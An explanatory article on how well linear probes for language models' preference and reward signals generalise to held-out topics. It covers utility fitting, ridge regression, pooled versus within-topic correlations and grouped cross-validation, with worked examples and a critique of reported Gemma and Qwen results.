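# Linear probes for preference and reward signals in language models: how well they generalise across topics

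## What are preference signals, reward signals and linear probes?

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to predict a property of what the network is processing. In language models, the systems behind chatbots, researchers have trained probes to detect deception and to tell true statements from false ones. More recent work uses probes to predict preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted probes that predict which of two states of the world a model will pick. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did the same for tasks that users might set, such as maths problems, stories and requests for harmful advice. Other probes predict how well people will rate a response, or whether a half-finished solution will turn out to be correct.

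Every such probe learns from a limited set of prompts. A probe that predicts choices among maths problems and short stories might not work on legal questions, and its usefulness depends largely on whether it works on new topics. Judging this requires some knowledge of how language models work internally, how researchers turn choices into numbers, and how regression works.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

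Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B, the open-weight Google model used for most of the evidence on preference probes, has 62 layers. The numbers the model computes while processing a prompt are its activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

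Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, copies information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector at the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. Gilg and colleagues take their main Gemma readings at the end-of-turn token, the special token that closes the user's message, before the model has produced any of its answer.

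In Gemma-3-27B the vector has 5,376 entries. There is little reason to expect any single entry to mean something by itself because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the model would behave the same if the whole space were rotated together with the matrices that read from it and write to it. A direction in the space, which corresponds to a weighted combination of all the entries, is more likely to be meaningful. Training a linear probe is a way to search for a useful direction.

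### What a probe measures

The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations to predict the picture's category, without changing the network. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, the probes' error rate fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

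That fall is possible because a probe measures how conveniently a layer arranges its information. A later layer cannot hold information about the picture that the input lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion, printed once as an image and once as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the image would help somebody who had to run from the lion. A language model's activations are likewise computed from the text of the prompt, so a powerful enough reader of the text could in principle predict whatever a probe can predict from the activations.

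A probe can also score well on a property that the network never learned to represent and does not use. Alain and Bengio tried their probes on a digit classifier before training, when its weights were still random, and the random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%.

### Choices, ratings and expected success

Suppose a user asks a model to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. A probe might score tasks by predicting the model's own choices, such as whether it would choose this proof over a request for a limerick. Or it might score responses by predicting how people or a reward model would judge them, such as which of two finished proofs they would rate higher. (A reward model is a separate model that developers train to imitate human ratings, so that they can use its scores to train the main model.) A probe might also predict, halfway through the proof, whether the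 finished version will be correct or what reward the model is likely to receive.

Ratings and expected success are both reward signals, scores for how good a response or partial response is. The model's choices between tasks are a different kind of signal, a preference signal, and any of these three can differ from the others. A model may reliably choose proofs over limericks but get the proofs wrong. Readers may rate a fluent proof with a hidden error above a clumsy but correct one. The difference is clearest for requests for harmful advice. A chatbot tends to avoid such a task when it has an alternative, but human raters may give top marks to a polite refusal, so the same prompt can have a low score for the task and a high score for the response.

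So the fact that a probe predicts choices across many subjects does not show that a probe for response quality would also work across them, or vice versa. Developers use ratings and rewards to shape what models choose, so some overlap between the signals would not be surprising, but it needs to be measured for each pair of targets. Mazeika and colleagues warn that reward models "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values".

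Researchers measure "the model's own choice" in more than one way. Mazeika and colleagues describe two possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", ask which the model would prefer, and accept only A or B as a reply. This records a stated preference. Gilg and colleagues have the model choose which of two tasks to complete. This is closer to what economists call revealed preference, because the model then starts on the task it chose.

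### From choices to utilities

A probe needs a number to predict for each task, and choices come in pairs. Both groups bridge the gap with a Thurstonian model. It treats the value of an option as a little different on each occasion, scattered in a bell curve around an average μ, and the option with the higher value on the day wins. That average is the option's utility. If the scatter is the same for every option, and one chooses the unit of measurement to suit, the rule becomes

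P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Equal utilities give 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 84%, and a difference of 2 about 98%. An early research report from the same project as Gilg and colleagues' paper, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, states the rule in this form. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own scatter σ, and divide the difference in means by √(σA² + σB²) before applying Φ. An option on which the model wavers then counts for less in either direction.

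Suppose a model chooses between three tasks in pairs, ten times per pair. It picks a maths problem over a poem 8 times, the poem over a phishing email 7 times, and the maths problem over the phishing email 9 times. Taken alone, 8 out of 10 implies a utility difference of 0.84, because Φ(0.84) is 80%, and 7 out of 10 implies 0.52. These add up to a difference of 1.36 between the maths problem and the phishing email, but 9 out of 10 implies 1.28. No three utilities match all the results exactly, so the fit uses those that make the observed choices most probable. With the phishing email set to 0, these are about 0.50 for the poem and 1.32 for the maths problem. They give predicted rates of 79%, 69% and 91%, compared with the observed 80%, 70% and 90%.

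If the choices had formed a circle, with maths preferred to the poem, the poem to phishing and phishing to maths, no utilities would have fitted them well. The quality of the fit therefore indicates how coherent the choices are. Mazeika and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of sampled triples form such a circle for the largest models they tested.

Real studies have many more options, and comparing every pair quickly takes too many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same kind of utility model, put every pair of 144 scenarios to a language model ten times, for a total of 102,960 queries. The 6,000 tasks used by Gilg and colleagues would make almost 18 million pairs. Mazeika and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by starting with a random selection of pairs, fitting provisional utilities, and then concentrating on pairs whose utilities look close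 and whose options have been compared only a few times. With this procedure, the early report needed about 15 comparisons per task. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, Mazeika and colleagues ask in both orders, and Gilg and colleagues randomise the order.

A task's utility means only that the model tends to choose it over tasks with lower utilities in the same pool. Adding 5 to every utility in the example would not change any predicted choice, so the zero point is arbitrary. The phishing email's 0 does not mean that the model is indifferent to it, and a positive utility does not mean that the model "likes" a task. If the scatter is also a free parameter, the unit is arbitrary too. Raw utilities from separate fits therefore cannot be compared directly.

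### Fitting the probe

With a utility for every task, the researchers show the model each task on its own and record the residual-stream vector x, usually at one layer and one token. The comparisons in pairs served only to produce the utilities. The probe's prediction is

predicted utility = w·x + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of x, w·x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Gilg and colleagues call the fitted w the preference vector.

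Gilg and colleagues fit the Gemma probe on 4,000 tasks, but w has 5,376 weights, so minimising the squared error over the training tasks is not enough to determine w. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) explains that when the unknowns outnumber the observations, infinitely many choices of w fit the training data with no error. Most of them are useless on new data. Alain and Bengio had already cautioned that a probe with too many features can fit even random labels, in which case its readings are meaningless.

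Ridge regression deals with this by charging for large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (μi − w·xi − b)² + α‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training tasks, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the price. For any α above zero there is exactly one best w; *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) describes it as the weight vector that has the least error for its length.

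An example with two activations and one training task shows what the penalty does. Let x = (1, 1), let the utility be 2, and leave out b. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (100, −98) all fit perfectly, but on a new task with x = (1, 0) they predict 2, 1 and 100. Ridge with α = 0.5 gives the weights (0.8, 0.8), which predict 1.6 on the training task and a moderate 0.8 on the new one. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that, in general, ridge adds a small systematic error but can greatly reduce how much predictions vary with the training sample. Ridge regression also affects generalisation by dividing the weight between two activations that rise and fall together throughout the training data, as it does here, whether or not both have anything to do with preference.

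The best penalty α depends on the data, so Gilg and colleagues set aside 1,000 tasks to choose it and another 1,000 for testing. The results were not very sensitive to the choice. On Gemma, the correlation on the tuning tasks was 0.865 with a penalty of 1,000, 0.870 with 4,642 and 0.862 with 21,544.

### Two ways to score a probe

Those figures are Pearson correlations, written r. Each task has two deviations, its predicted utility minus the average prediction and its true utility minus the average true utility. r is the sum over tasks of the product of these deviations, divided by the square root of (sum of squared deviations of the predictions × sum of squared deviations of the utilities). It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the predictions plotted against the true utilities lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Adding a constant to all the predictions,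 or multiplying them by a positive factor, leaves r unchanged. This suits utilities, whose zero is arbitrary, but it also means that r is not lowered when a probe's scores are all too high by the same amount.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the task with the higher probe score. Random guessing would average 50%. Suppose that a probe gives the three tasks in the earlier example scores of 0.9 (maths), 0.1 (poem) and 0.3 (phishing), against utilities of 1.32, 0.50 and 0. Then r is 0.81, and the probe puts one of the three pairs, poem and phishing, in the wrong order. It correctly predicts 20 of the thirty individual choices, or 67%. The fitted utilities themselves would predict only 24, or 80%, because the model did not choose the same way every time. A pairwise accuracy that looks modest may therefore be close to the highest achievable. In the early report,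 a correlation of 0.86 went with a pairwise accuracy of 77%, and the gap between the two figures is not evidence against the probe.

### Evaluative and descriptive representations

A high score on either measure does not show what the probe has picked up. Gilg and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. It could be a descriptive representation, which encodes what something is, or an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable that thing is to the model in its current context. For example, one may represent an ice cream as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative).

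Safety researchers could use a probe that detects how a model evaluates things as an easy way to measure what the model favours in situations that nobody has tested. A probe that detects only subject matter could not do this. AI welfare researchers care about such probes because, under some theories, evaluative representations are necessary but not sufficient for moral status. Gilg and colleagues state that their experiments do not test for consciousness or welfare.

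Description and evaluation are hard to tell apart because they are correlated in the data. According to the early report, Gemma strongly prefers maths and fiction and strongly avoids harmful requests. A probe that had learned only to recognise those subjects would already predict a good part of the utilities, and the report warns that the probe may have learned nothing beyond "is this math?". Such a probe should fail on a subject missing from its training tasks, but one that had learned a descriptive property common to many subjects, such as how harmful or tedious a request is, might still work.

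## How does holding out a whole topic differ from a random split?

Researchers usually test a probe by splitting their prompts at random into a training set and a test set. With thousands of prompts, a random split puts examples of every topic in both sets, so the probe is tested on new prompts about topics it was trained on. A probe that only detects the topic can then score well by predicting each topic's average utility, even if it cannot tell which of two maths problems the model would choose.

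### What the topic alone can achieve

To work out how high such a probe would score, split each utility in two:

utility = topic average + deviation within the topic

If maths tasks have an average utility of 1.2, a maths task with a utility of 1.5 has a deviation of 0.3 from its topic average. The deviations in each topic add up to zero, so they are uncorrelated with the topic averages. The total variance of the utilities is therefore the variance between topics plus the variance within topics. S is the share of the total that lies between topics.

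Now take a probe that outputs the topic average for every task. The covariance between its predictions and the utilities equals the between-topic variance, because the deviations cancel out. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

r = √S

This probe reaches a correlation of 0.71 if half the variance lies between topics, and 0.87 if about three quarters does. The Gemma probe reaches about 0.87 on its tuning tasks. So a high correlation on a random split is weak evidence that a probe predicts preferences between tasks on the same topic, unless the between-topic share of the variance is known to be much lower.

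*Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (Bernett, Iversen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict how strongly a drug suppresses a line of cultured tumour cells. Each data point pairs a drug with a cell line, and the drug plays the role of the topic. Under a random split, simply predicting each drug's average response in the training data explained 67.5% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.82. A complex neural network reached a correlation of 0.91 overall, but only 0.56 among the data points for a single drug. When the researchers held out whole drugs, every model explained almost none of the variance, and none did significantly better than a formula built from averages.

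*Understanding the sources of performance in deep drug response models* (2025) uses the drug's training average as a baseline that any serious model has to beat. The equivalent for a preference probe is the average training utility of the task's topic, which requires topic labels but no activations. This baseline can't make a prediction for a held-out topic because the training data contains no tasks from that topic to average.

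### Leaving out one topic at a time

Statisticians call the remedy grouped cross-validation. Cross-validation means repeating the division into training and test data until every item has been in the test set once, and each such division is a fold. In the grouped version, all items from one group stay on the same side. Gilg and colleagues sort their tasks into 14 topics and leave out one at a time:

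1. Take every maths task out of the training data.
2. Fit the weights w and the constant b on tasks from the other 13 topics.
3. Apply this probe to the activations for the maths tasks and store the predictions.
4. Put maths back, take out the next topic and fit a new probe from scratch.
5. After 14 rounds, compare the stored predictions with the utilities.

Each task's prediction comes from a probe that was not trained on any tasks from that topic. The predictions come from 14 slightly different probes, so the score measures how well the fitting method generalises. For their other experiments, Gilg and colleagues use a preference vector fit on all topics together, so the score does not strictly apply to that vector.

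When maths is held out, the probe can't learn the average utility of maths tasks or any pattern in which maths tasks the model prefers. It also can't learn to use directions in the activations that are specific to maths. Ridge regression gives no weight to a direction along which the training tasks do not vary, because weight there would add to the penalty without reducing the error. Suppose mathematical notation shifts the activations along such a direction. A probe whose training data includes maths can put weight on that direction and so raise the score of every maths task, but a probe trained without maths gives it no weight.

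A probe can still score well on a held-out topic by relying on a descriptive property that many topics share, such as harmfulness.

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as domain generalisation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines this as learning from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and predicting in another domain from which the learner has no data. In domain adaptation, by contrast, the learner may use unlabelled examples from the new domain. A probe test becomes domain adaptation if researchers use the left-out topic's activations to centre or rescale the data before fitting, even if they never use its utilities.

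How much a probe's score drops when its test topic is left out of training depends on what the probe predicts. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) fitted linear probes to eight older and much smaller language models, using arguments about eight topics such as gun control and nuclear energy. They scored each probe from 0 to 100, once with all topics in both the training and test sets, and once with different topics in each. Probes for a word's part of speech dropped by only 0.5 points on average. Probes for whether an argument was for, against or neutral towards its topic dropped by 11 points, from about 53 to 42. BART was the best model for this second task when topics overlapped but came third when they did not, so a random split may not identify the model that does best on new topics.

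Waldis and colleagues attribute much of the gap to topic-specific vocabulary. Nouns behave the same way in any debate, but the words that signal opposition to nuclear energy are of little use in a debate about gun control. A probe for utilities should lose little performance on a held-out topic if the model's choices depend on something as general as harmfulness, but a lot if the model's reasons for preferring things differ from subject to subject.

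More recent models also show large gaps. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports results for probes that detect malicious prompts. The chance that a probe ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one was 0.998 under random folds, but fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 when a whole dataset was held out. The result varied widely with the dataset.

A probe that stays equally accurate on a held-out topic may still not have found a general preference signal. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated networks that process two hidden variables. A linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly from a network with random weights once the network was about 100 units wide. Testing the probe outside its training conditions distinguished random from trained networks at small and moderate widths, but very wide random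 networks did nearly as well as trained ones. They conclude that transfer to new conditions is a necessary but not sufficient test. Their results concern networks for images and a stricter notion of representation than most preference research needs, but the same reasoning applies to preference probes. Failure on new topics is strong evidence against a general preference signal, but success could have several explanations.

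### Pooled and within-topic correlations

After the last round, researchers can score the predictions with a pooled correlation, computed over all topics together, or a within-topic correlation, computed inside each topic and then averaged. Gilg and colleagues pool the predictions for their main result. In a separate experiment, where they repeatedly remove the probe's direction and fit a new probe, they average the correlations over 13 topics.

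A probe can have a high pooled correlation even if it ranks the tasks within every topic in the wrong order. Suppose there are three topics with two tasks each, and the utilities are 2.5 and 1.5 for maths, 0.5 and −0.5 for fiction, and −1.5 and −2.5 for legal questions. A probe that gets each topic's average right but reverses the order within it could predict 1.5 and 2.5 for maths, −0.5 and 0.5 for fiction, and −2.5 and −1.5 for legal questions. The products of predictions and utilities sum to 14.5 and the squares of each sum to 17.5, so the pooled correlation is 14.5 / 17.5, or 0.83, while the within-topic correlation is −1.

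| Predictions (maths; fiction; legal) | Pooled r | Within-topic r |
|---|---|---|
| Correct averages, no differences inside topics (2, 2; 0, 0; −2, −2) | 0.96 | undefined |
| Correct averages, reversed order inside topics (1.5, 2.5; −0.5, 0.5; −2.5, −1.5) | 0.83 | −1 |
| Correct order inside topics, equal averages (0.5, −0.5; 0.5, −0.5; 0.5, −0.5) | 0.29 | 1 |

The within-topic correlation in the top row is undefined because the predictions do not vary inside a topic, so the formula would divide by zero. The probe in the bottom row predicts every deviation from the topic mean exactly, but its pooled correlation is only 0.29 because it misses the differences between topics, which make up 91% of the variance here.

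The general relationship follows from splitting the predictions in the same way as the utilities. If S′ is the share of the predictions' variance that lies between topics, then

pooled r = r_between × √(S × S′) + r_within × √((1 − S) × (1 − S′))

where r_between compares the topics' average predictions with their average utilities, counting each topic in proportion to its size, and r_within compares the deviations. (This r_within uses the deviations of all topics together, so it can differ slightly from an average of separate correlations.) For the reversed probe, both shares are 0.914, and the formula gives 0.914 − 0.086, or 0.83 again. When S and S′ are both large, even a complete failure inside topics barely lowers the pooled figure.

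The extreme version is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population changes direction within its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that it is more common than people think. In gene research, *Context-dependent correlations mislead transcriptomic network inference in bulk and single-cell data* (2026) warns that a pooled correlation can disagree with every one of the separate correlations it summarises. In a simulation in *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, there was no correlation inside any group, but differences between the group averages alone produced pooled correlations from −0.56 to 0.48.

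Even if it is inflated, the pooled correlation can reflect a probe's ability to generalise to new topics. Under a random split, a probe can learn each topic's average from the training data, so getting the averages right may only be recall. If no legal question appeared in training and the probe still places legal questions below fiction, it has generalised. Someone who wants to know whether a model will avoid a new category of request needs a probe that can do this, and may not care how it ranks two requests within the category. The reversed probe would be useful for that purpose if it could place each topic without training on it, but it would tend to rank two legal questions in the wrong order.

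Pairwise accuracy has the same ambiguity. The reversed probe orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, and each of its three errors is on a pair of items from the same topic. With 14 topics of equal size, only about 7% of randomly drawn pairs would come from the same topic, so overall accuracy would mostly reflect comparisons between topics.

### Why correlations inside a topic tend to be lower

The within-topic correlation can be lower than the pooled correlation even when the probe's errors are no larger, because utilities usually cover a narrower range inside one topic than across all of them. Suppose that topics account for 75% of the variance in utilities, and that a probe's predictions are the true utilities plus random errors of the same size in every topic. If the variance of the errors is a third of the total variance of the utilities, the pooled correlation is 0.87. Inside a typical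 topic, the utilities have only a quarter of their overall variance, so the correlation drops to 0.65.

So a fall from 0.87 to 0.65 would not show that this probe is less accurate within topics. But a probe that outputs only topic averages would also have a pooled correlation of 0.87 with these utilities, even though it could not distinguish between tasks on the same topic. The within-topic correlation separates the two probes, but it is not directly comparable with a pooled correlation. A fairer comparison would be between the within-topic correlation when the topic is left out of training and the within-topic correlation under a random split. Both cover the same range of utilities, so the difference reflects what the probe loses when its training data lack the topic.

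The average also depends on how much weight each topic gets. A simple average gives a topic with 20 tasks the same weight as one with 600. With 20 tasks, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, so a few small topics can move the average considerably. Weighting by size reduces this noise but lets the largest topics dominate. *Systematic identification of pan-cancer single-gene expression biomarkers in drug high-throughput screens* (2026), which also cites Simpson's paradox, computes correlations within each tissue type and reports both a weighted and an unweighted average. Listing the result for every topic would be better still, because an average can hide a topic on which the probe fails.

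### How pooling can make a probe look worse

Pooling can also lower the score. When a probe has little information, its predictions tend towards the average of its training data, which depends on the topic held out. In the constructed example, a probe that always outputs the average utility of its training tasks would predict −1 for both maths tasks, 0 for both fiction tasks and 1 for both legal questions. These predictions rank the topics in reverse order of their actual average utility, so the pooled correlation is −0.96, rather than the 0 one might expect from a probe with no information.

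Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) call this distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. They prove that when researchers leave out one item at a time, the training average and the left-out item's value have a correlation of exactly −1. They also trained ordinary classifiers on random data, where the average score in a fair test should be 0.5, and logistic regression scored 0.23.

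In their simulations, the bias shrank as they left out more items at once, because large random groups have similar averages. Leaving out a whole topic does not reduce the bias in the same way, because topic averages differ even if each topic contains hundreds of tasks. If all topics are the same size, a probe that outputs only the training average has a pooled correlation of −√S, regardless of the number of topics.

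The effect on a good probe should still be small. With 14 topics of equal size, leaving out one whose average is 1 above the overall average lowers the training average by 1/13, or about 0.08. A probe that predicts topic averages even moderately well will easily outweigh this shift. Austin and colleagues found the same pattern in real datasets, where correcting the bias made little difference for models that performed well and much more for weak ones.

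Strong penalties make the problem worse because they pull predictions closer to the training average. Austin and colleagues' classifiers scored 0, the worst possible result, on random data with the strongest penalties. Choosing the ridge penalty by its pooled score may therefore lead to a penalty that is too weak. The bias persisted when Austin and colleagues tuned the penalty in a separate inner loop.

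Austin and colleagues advise against subtracting the training average from each prediction afterwards to correct the bias, because this made some models look better than they were. They prefer to remove selected training items so that the average stays nearly constant from fold to fold, although for numerical targets such as utilities this reduces the bias without eliminating it. Computing the correlation separately within each topic avoids the problem, because constant shifts do not affect a correlation. However, the result no longer shows whether the probe placed the topic correctly relative to the others.

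### How broad a topic should be

All these scores depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between topics. If algebra and geometry were separate topics, the test would be easier, because a probe tested on algebra could still learn from geometry. If every task were its own topic, the test would be almost the same as a random split. Holding out maths, coding and science together as one technical topic would make the test much harder.

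Bernett and colleagues measured a difference of this kind. After removing the average effects of drugs and cell lines from the data, they tested a random forest on cell lines missing from its training data and found a correlation of 0.43. The correlation fell to 0.29 when they left out every cell line from the same type of tissue, so the model had apparently relied on related cell lines. They also warn that leaving out one drug at a time may be too lenient if a drug with a very similar structure remains in the training data.

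Leaving out a broad topic also removes more training data. With 4,000 tasks, a probe would train on about 3,700 if there were 14 equal topics but on only 3,000 if there were four. Some of the drop in its score could come from having fewer examples, which researchers can check by measuring how much the score falls when they remove the same number of tasks at random. Finer topics also raise S, because smaller groups capture more of the variation in utilities, so a between-topic share means little without a list of the topics.

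Gilg and colleagues had a language model propose categories from a sample of tasks, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign each task to one of them. Claude and a second model, Gemini, gave the same main label to 88.2% of the 2,822 tasks that both labelled from a shared set. Some disagreement is unavoidable because real requests don't fit neatly into subjects. In their examples, a problem about colliding steel balls counts as maths, and a task that begins by defining coprime integers counts as coding, so the probe still trains on the coprime integers task when maths is held out.

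They also group the tasks by source, such as a collection of competition maths problems or one of real chatbot conversations. They remove each source in turn, refit the utilities and the probe, and compare the new weight vector with the original. This checks whether the direction depends on any single source, but it cannot replace holding out a topic because it does not measure how well the probe predicts utilities for the removed tasks.

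The number of topics also limits the conclusion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that choosing a method by its average score over left-out domains assumes that the available and new domains come from the same distribution of domains. Using this average to predict performance on new topics requires the same assumption. Six thousand tasks in 14 topics provide many examples of how well a probe ranks tasks, but only 14 of how well it works on a topic left out of training. Bernett and colleagues make a similar point about drug data, where about 400,000 response curves come from only 886 cell lines and 545 compounds.

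### Choosing the layer and penalty without the missing topic

Researchers choose settings such as the layer, the token and the ridge penalty before they fit the final probe. If they try many combinations and keep the one that works best on the left-out topic, that topic has influenced the probe even though none of its tasks were in the training data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz show how much this can matter. They tested methods on coloured images of handwritten digits, in which the relationship between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. A method designed to find features that work in every domain was 51.8% accurate when they chose its settings using only the training domains, and 70.2% accurate when they chose them using the test domain. This was an extreme case. Averaged over seven datasets, choosing settings on the test domain improved ordinary training by only about 2 percentage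 points. They do not consider this a valid way to compare methods.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) likewise rejects it as unrealistic and compares two alternatives. One pools validation data from all the training domains. The other reserves a whole domain only for choosing settings. For a preference probe, the second could mean training on 12 topics, choosing the layer and penalty on legal questions, and testing on maths. Waldis and colleagues similarly use separate sets of topics for training, tuning and testing.

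Nested cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. Researchers set aside one topic, such as maths, and leave out each of the remaining 13 in turn. They pick the settings with the best average score, fit the probe again on all 13 topics, and test it on maths. They repeat this for every topic. Trying five layers with ten penalties each would take 14 × 13 × 50, or 9,100 fits, plus 14 final ones, which is feasible because ridge regression takes little compute.

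Leaving out topics in the inner loop is not necessarily the best way to choose settings. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ordinary validation data from the training domains led to better choices on several datasets. Whichever rule researchers use, a fair test requires that the held-out topic play no part in the choice.

Gilg and colleagues choose the layer and token once for each model, by the correlation on held-out tasks, and do not describe a separate choice for each topic they leave out. Using one choice for every topic probably makes little difference on Gemma, because the three candidate tokens around the end of the user's message gave correlations within 0.01 of each other and the scores stayed roughly level from layer 26 to layer 35.

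## How well does a preference probe predict choices on topics it never saw?

Mazeika and colleagues fitted the first probes for a language model's utilities, using outcomes instead of tasks. They compiled 500 one-sentence descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a ceramic coffee mug", and passed each one separately through three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They fitted the utilities and the probe in a single step. The probe outputs a mean and a variance for each outcome, and training adjusts its weights until these numbers reproduce the model's choices as closely as possible.

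The probe's accuracy stayed near chance in smaller models and approached that of utilities fitted without activations as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also found that deeper layers gave better results. They report the highest test accuracy of any layer for each model, so their scores are slightly optimistic. The probe may do poorly in small models because they have no linear representation of utility, or because their choices, which were less coherent than those of larger models, are too erratic for any utilities to predict.

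These scores come from an easy test. Mazeika and colleagues evaluate fitted utilities on randomly sampled pairs of outcomes that they kept out of the fitting, and they describe no other split for the probes. The outcomes in a test pair can still appear in other pairs, and the 8,965 pairs used for fitting include each outcome about 36 times, so the probe has almost certainly trained on both. With thousands of weights and only 500 outcomes to fit, the probe could also learn a separate utility for each outcome without finding any pattern they share. High accuracy on such pairs therefore does not show that the probe would work on a new outcome, let alone a new kind of outcome.

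Even if the data were split by outcome, the training set would still contain outcomes similar to those in the test set. For example, the list includes both "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000", as well as several descriptions of spending a few hours on writing or design.

### The scores on left-out topics

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which Gilg posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, reports a test by topic. Gemma-3-27B chose between pairs of tasks from five public collections:

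- WildChat, real messages that people sent to ChatGPT
- Alpaca, short general instructions
- MATH, competition mathematics problems
- BailBench, mostly harmful requests that tend to make models refuse
- STRESS-TEST, prompts that put a model's values in conflict

Gilg trained the probe on 10,000 tasks, then ran a second round of comparisons on 4,000 new ones and fitted separate utilities to those. He used half of the new tasks to choose the ridge penalty and half to test the probe. On the test tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.86. When he divided the tasks into 12 topics and left out one topic at a time, the correlation was 0.82.

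The probe predicts 77% of pairwise choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and about 87% for the fitted utilities, which set the upper limit. The probe therefore achieves 27 of the roughly 37 percentage points of possible improvement over guessing.

For their May 2026 paper, since revised, Gilg and colleagues repeated the test with the smaller pool of 6,000 tasks and a new set of 14 topics. They also tested Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger open-weight model from Alibaba, reading its activations at the last token before its answer. Both models' probes beat a text-encoder baseline, and the margin was wider on topics left out of training.

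| Model and training tasks | Topics | r, new tasks on familiar topics | r, left-out topics | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, 10,000 tasks | 12 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-27B, 4,000 tasks | 14 | 0.867 | 0.834 | 0.033 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 14 | 0.943 | 0.872 | 0.071 |

The two Gemma results agree closely, although the later probe was trained on 4,000 tasks rather than 10,000. Leaving out a topic also shrinks the training set, but given this agreement, the smaller set probably explains little of the fall on unseen topics. The agreement is weaker evidence that the result would hold for other models and tasks, because the same project used the same model and the same five collections both times.

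### Conflicting figures for the same probe

Other parts of the paper give different correlations for what looks like the same Gemma probe. Gilg and colleagues report 0.825 at layer 32 and the end-of-turn token when they compare 20 layers, and 0.870 at layer 32 when they check the ridge penalty. The 0.870 comes from the tasks they used to choose the penalty, so it should be slightly higher than a test score such as 0.867, but this does not explain the 0.825.

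A comparison with Qwen gives another figure for Gemma, 0.874, "at the layer Gemma is steered". Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Elsewhere in the paper, Gilg and colleagues steer Gemma at layer 23, but the comparison of layers found the highest scores between layers 26 and 35. Most likely, some experiments used an earlier probe, a different training set or different test tasks, but the paper does not confirm this.

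The gap between 0.825 and 0.870 is larger than the 0.033 that Gemma loses on left-out topics, so that loss is meaningful only if both scores used to calculate it come from the same analysis. They seem to, because Gilg and colleagues describe a single pool of held-out tasks for both. However, they say this pool has 4,000 tasks, while their main description of the data leaves only 1,000 for testing. The paper also has 4,000 training tasks, and the early report had 4,000 evaluation tasks, so the figure could be a mistake or left over from that report.

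A larger pool of tasks gives more precise scores. Gilg and colleagues compute 95% confidence intervals with a standard formula that treats every task as an independent draw. For a correlation of 0.834, the interval is 0.824 to 0.843 with 4,000 tasks and 0.814 to 0.852 with 1,000. Neither interval includes the uncertainty from testing only 14 topics, and that uncertainty could well be larger.

### What a fall of 0.03 or 0.07 means

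The squared correlation is the share of the variance in utilities that the probe's predictions explain, after the best linear rescaling. The unexplained share rises from 25% on familiar topics to 30% on left-out ones for Gemma's probe, and from 11% to 24% for Qwen's. Qwen's probe still predicts better on left-out topics, but its lead shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6. Comparing the models only on a random split would therefore overstate how much better Qwen's preferences can be predicted on new topics.

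Because these correlations are pooled, the fall could come from misplacing the missing topic or from ranking its tasks less accurately. How large either error must be depends on S, the between-topic share of the variance in utilities. If the predictions have the same between-topic share, the formula for the pooled correlation simplifies to

S × r_between + (1 − S) × r_within

If the probe places every topic as well as before and all of the loss occurs inside topics, the within-topic correlation must fall by the pooled fall divided by 1 − S:

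| Share of variance between topics | Fall in within-topic r, Gemma | Fall in within-topic r, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.28 |

If all of the loss came from misplacing topics, the between-topic correlation would fall by the same amounts in the opposite order, with the largest fall at 25%. A pooled fall of 0.07 could therefore reflect either a modest or a severe loss of accuracy.

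Gilg and colleagues don't report S or a within-topic correlation in the text of their paper. They plot an average over left-out topics for the experiment that removes the probe's direction, but they don't state its starting value. With S and one correlation per topic, readers could tell which kind of error the probe makes.

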